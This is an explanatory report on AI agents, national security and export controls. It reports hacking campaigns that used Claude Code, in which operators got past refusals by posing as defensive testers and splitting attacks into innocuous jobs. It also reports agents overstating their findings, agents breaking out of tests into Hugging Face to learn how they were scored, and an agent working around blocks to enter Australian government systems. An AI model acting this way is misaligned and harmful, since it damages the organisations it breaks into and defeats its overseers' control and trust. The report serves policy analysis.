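# Agentic AI and National Security: Export Controls and International Governance

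## What AI agents are and how export controls work

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps with little human input. People who once asked a language model how to do a job can now have an agent do it. Governments treat agents as a national security matter because agents can break into computers and sometimes go beyond what their operators allowed, and because armed forces want them for intelligence work and planning. The United States and China make the leading models, and most other countries rely on one or the other.

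Export controls are the rules a government uses to decide which goods, software and knowledge may leave its territory, who may receive them and for what purpose. Legislators wrote them mainly for physical goods shipped across borders, such as weapons, machine tools and chemicals. An AI agent is partly a file, partly a service running in a data centre and partly a set of passwords, so these rules suit some parts of it better than others. International governance means the agreements, promises and shared standards that states use to try to manage a technology together.

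### The parts of an agent

Experts have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) describes an agent's architecture as perception, cognition, action and learning. For questions of control, it is more useful to divide an agent into the model, the scaffold, the tools and the permissions, because different people own and supply these parts.

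The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce new text. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, store what it learned, and anyone who obtains the file can copy them. The scaffold is the software around the model. *The Rise of Agentic AI* (Atir, 2025) attributes four functions to it: keeping information from one session to the next, splitting a large goal into smaller ones, calling tools, and changing the plan when results come back. Tools are other programs the agent can operate, such as a web browser, a database or a command line. Permissions are the accounts, keys, network connections and spending limits that the operator grants.

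Suppose a hospital asks an agent to find and update every server on its network that runs an outdated database program. The scaffold sends the model this request with a list of the available tools. The model writes a plan and, as a first step, an instruction to scan a range of addresses. It cannot run the scan itself, so the scaffold reads the instruction, runs the scanning program and returns the output. The output lists twelve servers, three of them outdated. The model calls for a backup of the first outdated server and then installs the update, but the installation fails. From the error message, the model infers that another program has a file open, so it closes that program and tries again. It then checks the server's version number to confirm that the update worked, and moves on to the next server. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or cost.

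Suppose the third server rejects the agent's password, and the agent has found an administrator's password in a backup file. A simple script would stop, but the agent may try the password because that serves the goal. Whether it gets in depends on how the hospital configured its systems, even if the hospital intended something different. An act that goes beyond what the operator permitted, and that no person ordered, is an unauthorised action. If a criminal had directed the same agent against the hospital, the harm would be misuse, even though the model, scaffold and tools could be identical.

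A chatbot uses the same sort of model but lacks most of this, so it answers and waits for the next message. The distinction has become less clear because popular chat products now search the web and run code, and Rickli and Knappe treat agency as a matter of degree. Ordinary automation differs from an agent because it follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. A script that installs updates every night, for example, may run for years without supervision. In Rickli and Knappe's terms, it has autonomy, the power to act independently, but little agency, the ability to reach goals in complex surroundings by adapting.

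Autonomous weapons are a separate category, defined by what the system does. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. A ship's radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles can meet that definition without a language model. An agent that drafts supply plans for an army does not meet it, though an agent connected to a weapon could.

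### How far autonomy has come

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. Its unit is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then joins a model to a scaffold, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

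p = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a))

The constants a and b come from the agent's results. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which b·log t equals a, which makes p one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and an agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task.

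In its January 2026 recalculation, METR (2026) put the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March 2026 changed its measurements somewhat. The first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. The January data gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In May 2026, METR added another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

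The ceiling has several causes. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or longer, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's score was 170 to 729 minutes. The scaffold also affects scores somewhat. OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes in one testing setup and 78 in another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 in the first and 164 in the second.

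Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

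METR published a new round of tests on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. Both figures come from press accounts and deserve some caution. In the same round, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

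AI companies' internal records suggest that agents can reliably complete only shorter tasks than METR's benchmark indicates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore still failed on most tasks in both ranges, which are far shorter than the horizons METR reports. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents at Google reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. For OpenAI, the figure is 16 minutes after Naam adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI.

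Part of the gap arises because the two sides measure different things. METR times a newcomer to the project, who needs longer than a resident expert, and its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program. Company research is less self-contained and harder to score. For national security, METR's figures are probably less misleading than Naam's comparison suggests, at least for hacking. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and a break-in has a checkable result, such as whether a login works. A 50% success rate is also more useful to an attacker who can make many attempts than to an employer, although failed attempts may alert the defender. METR's time horizons are a poor guide to work that depends on judgement, such as planning a campaign or choosing a target.

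### The vocabulary of export control

Three departments share the work of export control in the United States (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Treasury runs financial sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce handles most AI controls, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Before controlling an emerging technology under the Act, the government is to consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread.

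When an American firm sends a rack of advanced AI chips to a data centre in Brazil, it is exporting an item, which under the Regulations can be physical goods, software or technology (the know-how to develop, make or use something). The firm finds the chips' classification number on the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items, and uses it to check whether sending them to Brazil requires a licence, the government's permission for that particular transfer. Commerce can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. If the Brazilian buyer later ships the rack to Vietnam, that is a re-export, and US law still applies even though neither party is American. The Regulations also cover some goods made wholly abroad using US technology or equipment.

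No shipment need take place at all. If the firm shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese citizen working in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to China, a deemed export. (Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.)

An item not on the list can still need a licence under an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer will do with it or who the buyer is. The standard example is an ordinary computer bound for a missile programme. Commerce can also notify a single company, through an is-informed letter, that it now needs a licence for specified transfers. The letter takes effect without the public process that a new regulation usually involves, so the government can act within days, and competitors may not know the terms.

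The Regulations sort countries into groups. The most important group for AI is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The US chip rules have also used D:5 to cover companies headquartered in those countries, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country may need a licence that other companies there do not.

China controls exports under two separate legal regimes. Under the Export Control Law of 2020 and dual-use regulations that took effect in December 2024, the Ministry of Commerce keeps a list of dual-use items and licenses their export, much as the American system does. The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export is based on foreign-trade law and covers know-how that leaves China through a sale, an investment or technical cooperation. Prohibited technologies may not be exported, and restricted ones need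 a licence. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the responsible ministries added personalised recommendation algorithms to the restricted category. The catalogue can therefore cover software that is not a weapon component.

All of this is national law, which a government can change alone. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that join it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does for nuclear weapons. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or a company, and breaking it usually harms only the reputation of whoever made it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states align their control lists for arms and dual-use goods, is closer to a voluntary commitment than to a treaty, since each member decides on its own licences. China is not a member. Technical standards specify how to build, connect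 or test something. Atir describes two such protocols for agents: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which links an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different suppliers pass work to one another. A standard is not binding until a law or a contract refers to it, although a product that does not follow a common one may be unable to connect to anything else.

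### What a state can try to control

A government that wants to keep capable agents from a rival can restrict the chips, the model's weights, access to the model, or the agent itself. Chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones, so an exporting state can count them, at least until they change hands abroad. Weights are a file that a developer can guard, but once a copy is leaked or stolen, or the developer publishes them as an open-weight model, export licensing cannot recover them.

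Access means using a model or chips that stay in someone else's data centre. Only questions and answers cross the border, and the provider can refuse a customer, keep records and cut off service. A state can therefore control access through providers such as Anthropic, which received a US order in June 2026. Controls on the agent itself would cover the scaffold, the tools and the know-how for connecting them to a model, which China's draft catalogue addresses. Scaffolds look easy to replace, since METR chooses among several, including ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, depending on the model it is testing. Permissions are even harder for an exporting state to control because whoever runs the agent sets them, usually in another country and after the transfer. Only a provider that still hosts the model can restrict the agent's actions from outside.

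## States and criminals using agents to attack

A provider that hosts a model can also monitor how customers use it. Most public knowledge of misuse, in which a person directs an agent to do harm, comes from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Since 2025 it has published accounts of hacking operations that it found on its service and shut down. British government bodies have also tested agents on simulated networks. These tests are better documented than Anthropic's accounts, but nobody was defending the networks.

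### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts that used Claude Code, its agent for programmers. It spent ten days tracing the activity, banned accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

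The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of the agent. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators posed as staff of a legitimate security firm carrying out defensive tests. Each job looked ordinary on its own, and the agent lacked the context to identify the attack's purpose.

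A person chose the target. The agent mapped the organisation's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported what it found, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, the agent collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened. A person reviewed these findings and approved access to the most sensitive systems. The agent then searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and wrote a summary, which a person used to choose what to take. Throughout, the agent kept notes that let the operators resume after a break or hand the work to someone else. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions.

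Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. In another, the agent worked on a database for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

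The agent also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have login details that did not work or secrets that turned out to be public. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle may not last, because software can do much of the checking, for example by trying a password to see whether it works. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic caught later had built a re-testing step into the workflow.

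*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source, and thought that what was new was the coordination and volume. Anthropic's own description of the tools matches theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, also suspect AI developers of advertising the dangers of their products to impress investors. The news site AI CERTs cites unnamed researchers who urged caution because there had been little independent validation.

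There are good reasons for that caution. Anthropic first announced that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The full report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security firms could look for in their own records. It also does not explain how Anthropic used request volumes and activity patterns to estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. That estimate measures the quantity of work, and people still made the decisions the campaign depended on. A fair reading is that a few capable operators worked at the scale of a much larger team and failed against most of their targets.

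### Later campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described an extortion operation run with Claude Code, but people had directed that operation closely. A year later, the looser human direction seen in GTG-1002 had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it lists technical traces for several of them.

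One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It was especially interested in military drones and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Its agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware and, when one could, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Attackers used to have to pay skilled people to replace detected tools, but this group could replace them almost automatically.

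A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates in Hunan province had agents search security products and network equipment around the clock for unreported flaws. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations worldwide, but its members worked hands-on only against victims inside China.

Criminals used agents in much the same way. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work. One French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist then built a site where visitors could search by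 name for people affiliated with a political movement.

The activist's month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to their victims' keys when they found them. Stolen keys make it harder to enforce any control that depends on knowing the customer, because the provider sees a legitimate account and a licence check on its owner would find nothing wrong.

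Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) relayed the company's summary that people often oversaw the operations rather than carrying them out themselves. But in parts of the Russian operation, a person made each targeting decision, and Anthropic notes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy lets one person attack more victims, but the damage to each depends mostly on what the attacker finds in the victim's systems.

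Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such campaigns are. A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts had sought offensive tools such as malware. This was the most common use, but writing malware does not require an agent that can run a campaign.

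Both collections also leave out everyone who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model privately. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers who run open-weight models privately need no account and leave no records with a provider. None of the hacking cases in the September report involved Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. The main public evidence about those two models comes from tests.

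### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over, from a first survey to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

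In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, later completed it in 1 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

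Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and the difference between three successes and six could be luck. The trend across models is more reliable. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each tenfold increase in the computing budget brought a similar gain in performance, with no sign of a plateau.

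Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, reported on how AI models performed in a realistic simulation of an attack on a company. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The leading model of early 2026 completed nearly six times more steps than the leading model at the start of that period, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the whole attack. The NCSC also found that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

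AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software, but requires an 80% success rate and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

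The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The present rate is much harder to establish because the tasks have become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

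A completed run on the 32-step range is limited evidence of what a model could do in a real attack. The model starts inside the network, whereas a real attacker must first get in. The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has been given access, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. The test also does not measure how many real networks are as weak as the simulated one, which matters just as much for the size of the threat.

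Other researchers have begun to include defences in their tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges (2026)* tested attacking agents on several simulated networks, first undefended and then with defending agents. The attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time in the undefended networks and 0 to 55% of the time in the defended ones. Undefended tests therefore probably overstate what agents can do against an alert organisation, although a success rate as high as 55% is still a concern. *AgentCyberRange (2026)*, from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports that leading systems can complete part of a realistic attack and can alter their attack code to get past a computer's defensive software.

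Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* cites sceptics' argument that the launch of GPT-5.5 led to no cyber catastrophe, even though it equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about espionage, since successful spies stay hidden, and about crime, since gangs take time to adopt new tools.

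### Whether agents favour attackers

People who think agents favour attackers usually argue that agents make attacks cheaper to attempt, allow more people to attempt them, and find weaknesses faster than defenders can patch them.

The best-supported claim is that agents make attempts cheaper. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker pays c/p on average for each success. At £65 an attempt and a success rate of 3 in 10, each success costs about £217. The two figures come from different tests, and the models that finished AISI's test network may well have cost more to run. But even at ten times the price, a success would cost roughly as much as 20 hours of a specialist's time at £100 an hour, and the attacker could run many attempts at once. The calculation leaves out the risk of being noticed. A defender who detects a failed attempt may fix the vulnerability, so a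 second attempt against an alert target is less likely to work.

Zhang and colleagues see a lasting asymmetry, because defenders pay continually for tools, monitoring and training while attackers pay very little for each additional attempt. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays a stronger claim that the writer Drew Breunig drew from AISI's results, that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. That claim goes beyond AISI's range tests, which measured movement through a deliberately weak network, not the search for new flaws in well-made software. It also overlooks an advantage of defence, since the maker of a widely used program pays once to find and fix a flaw, and every customer who installs the update benefits.

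The claim that there will be more attackers rests mainly on Anthropic's cases. CyberScoop wrote that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases support this only in part. The Russian group appears to have had a state behind it, ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and one of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company. The lone activist is the best example, but Anthropic does not say how skilled that person was beforehand. Nobody has compared similar attackers with and without agents. The cases show more clearly that people who could already hack can now attack many more victims. A government deciding whom to deny access would find this easier to deal with than an increase in new attackers, since it can list known groups but not newcomers.

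Patching is the least measured part of the argument. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI systems may already be finding weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them. A speaker quoted in ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* warned that AI would quickly expose organisations that patch too slowly or keep old systems running. None of these sources gives patching times before and after such models appeared, but the mechanism is plausible. An agent can find a flaw and write the repair within hours, while a hospital still has to test the update, take equipment out of service and find someone to install it. Attackers can use the published repair to locate the flaw, and Anthropic has seen criminals race to exploit such flaws before organisations install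 the repair.

Defenders are also using AI to find and fix flaws. In a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found and patched flaws in real open-source software. In July 2025 Google's agent Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers knew about, which let the developers fix it before anyone exploited it. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* (Witts, 2026) reports a senior NCSC official's account that the UK government uses frontier models to find flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find.

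Figures for everyday defence are less reliable. Security companies claim to have cut investigations from hours to minutes, but they sell the service. A 2024 IBM survey found that organisations making extensive use of AI in security saved more than two million dollars per breach on average, but agents were not yet common, and organisations that buy such tools probably have larger security budgets anyway. Still, cheap labour from agents could help defenders as well as attackers. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide shortage of security workers at nearly four million, and agents could do some of the monitoring and first response that those workers would have done.

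Most attacks with agents still depend on ordinary security failings. According to Anthropic, none of the operations in its September report relied on an entirely new technique, and the attackers got in through stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing. New Zealand's cyber security agency (NCSC NZ) tells organisations in *Frontier AI* (2026) that effective security controls remain the best line of defence. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August 2026 that AI does not yet create access where basic security is sound, which is probably a little too strong now. Installing every available update might not have kept out the French-speaking activist, who used a previously undocumented flaw in common website software to enter at least four sites.

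The balance between attack and defence probably differs from one defender to another, as Woodward and Rogoyski argue, drawing on earlier work by Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and international security. Slayton holds that both attack and defence depend on what it costs an organisation to build and manage the necessary skills. A bank or a large software company can have agents search its own code and watch its network all night. A small hospital with old equipment faces the same cheaper attacks but can make little use of agents for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski extend the point to countries. A state is in the same position as the hospital if its enemies use the leading models while its own defenders lose access to them, whether because of price or another government's export decision.

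## Agents that exceed their authority and breach other countries' systems

In the campaigns described so far, people chose the targets. In 2026, however, several AI developers found that their own agents had broken into outside organisations without anyone asking them to. One agent, working on a research task inside an American company, entered an Australian government portal and created a security problem for Australia.

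These break-ins count as unauthorised actions rather than misuse because no person ordered the harm. They also have a different cause from an ordinary software fault. If a programmer mistypes an address in a backup script, the script may copy files to a stranger's server every night until someone corrects the line. An agent that looks for another route when one is closed is working much as its developers intended, since they want it to keep going when a step fails. There is no faulty line to correct, and the agent may take a different route next time.

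These categories overlap in some cases. Operators rarely list everything they forbid, so it can be unclear whether an agent exceeded its permission or merely did something they didn't expect. If the people who build a test mistakenly leave a real system where the agent expects a practice target, most of the fault is theirs.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated, but the agents reached the internet and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In Hugging Face's records, the first recovered action is dated 9 July and the entry into its production systems 11 July. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to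 Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. It went to the police and published a warning on 16 July. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

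Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune that the agent was mapping out what it could do, somewhat cautiously, and was not trying to break things. METR, which published a brief independent investigation in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. It counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

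The July breach had precursors. OpenAI's technical report describes agents unexpectedly using a shared software store to communicate with one another in May. In early July, agents compromised the same store and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several warning signs and that its agents had also entered other outside systems.

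### Other developers and controlled tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had misconfigured, some as early as April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public repository of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. These cases fit the definition less clearly than OpenAI's, because the agents had been set to attack something and Anthropic's configuration errors helped expose real organisations to them.

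A week later Meta said that its AI had hacked another company, according to a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The public knows about these breaches largely because the three developers, all American, disclosed them. Chinese agents may behave no better. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, warns in its release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to state explicit limits. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so if an agent built on it broke into a foreign network, there might be no developer with records of what happened.

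Company disclosures cannot show how often agents exceed their permission, because nobody knows how many runs took place without a breach. AISI counted both kinds of run in its tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8% of runs, though with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. An unsanctioned action in a test is not necessarily a break-in, and the rate in ordinary work could be quite different. Still, even a rate of one in a thousand runs would produce regular incidents at a company that runs thousands of agents.

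Such counts depend on testers examining the steps an agent took. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argues in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that companies should test how agents carry out a task as well as whether they finish it. An agent that broke into a government server to find an answer would have received full marks on a test that scored only the answer.

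### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Much of the press said OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that calling the models rogue shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed OpenAI's instruction to find complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced any limit on where those paths could lead. They conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations contain agents, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models to the public. The July breach supports this conclusion, since OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was for internal use only.

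The other side of the dispute blames the agents' own conduct. OpenAI says the actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, told the UN Security Council in September that leading companies' agents had behaved dangerously and "contrary to instructions", according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

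Woodward and Rogoyski are right that OpenAI should answer for the breach. An agent cannot pay a fine or redesign a test environment, and the warning signs make OpenAI's failure look worse. But their claim that the models simply followed instructions understates how far the models departed from them. OpenAI had asked the models to break into practice targets, and they avoided that work by entering another company's systems to learn about the test. The claim fits the Australian case even less well, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything.

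The two explanations also call for different fixes. Better isolation would have stopped the Hugging Face breach, whatever the models were inclined to do, but it is less useful when an agent needs the internet to do its job. That agent has to recognise a refusal and stop, or its operator has to notice quickly when it does not.

### The Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team gave a task to an experimental internal model that lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

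Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described what followed in his *Press conference* (2026) of 24 September. The website repeatedly blocked the agent, which looked for other ways to get the information and gained access to areas without permission. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The portal holds general statistics, and Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal information.

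The agent also entered other government systems, but accounts differ on how many. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports a total of three government websites, while UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian, reports Services Australia and three other systems.

OpenAI has said that it learned of the breach only in August. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the company formally notified the government by emailing a public mailbox on 10 September. Services Australia told the national cyber security centre on 15 September, the responsible minister heard at the end of that week, and Albanese heard at the weekend. He told the public on 24 September, exactly fourteen weeks after the breach and two weeks after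 OpenAI's notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages showing delays and worries in Canberra during those two weeks.

Hugging Face, by contrast, cut off its intruders without OpenAI's help two days after they entered its production systems. A government that relies on the developer to report a breach will learn of it only after the developer notices, and only if the developer chooses to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify a victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law that required them to do so.

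### Crime or accident

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data. A prosecutor has to show that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A court cannot convict an agent, because an agent is not a legal person. OpenAI is a legal person, but its researchers asked for spending figures, and the company says it did not authorise what the model did. Australian law allows a prosecutor to prove intent through a company's culture, but this would require evidence that OpenAI encouraged or tolerated break-ins.

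No court has decided whether the agent broke any current law, although HeadTopics states flatly that it did not. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. The absence of a prosecution is therefore weak evidence about whether there was an offence.

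"Accident" is also a poor description because, although it fits the lack of intent, it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the event. OpenAI was running an experimental model on the open internet without its usual safeguards, a month after other OpenAI agents had begun using shared systems in ways the company had not expected. This raises the question of whether OpenAI took enough care, even if it intended no harm. Australia could try to sue for negligence, but it would have to show damage, and Albanese called the direct effects minor.

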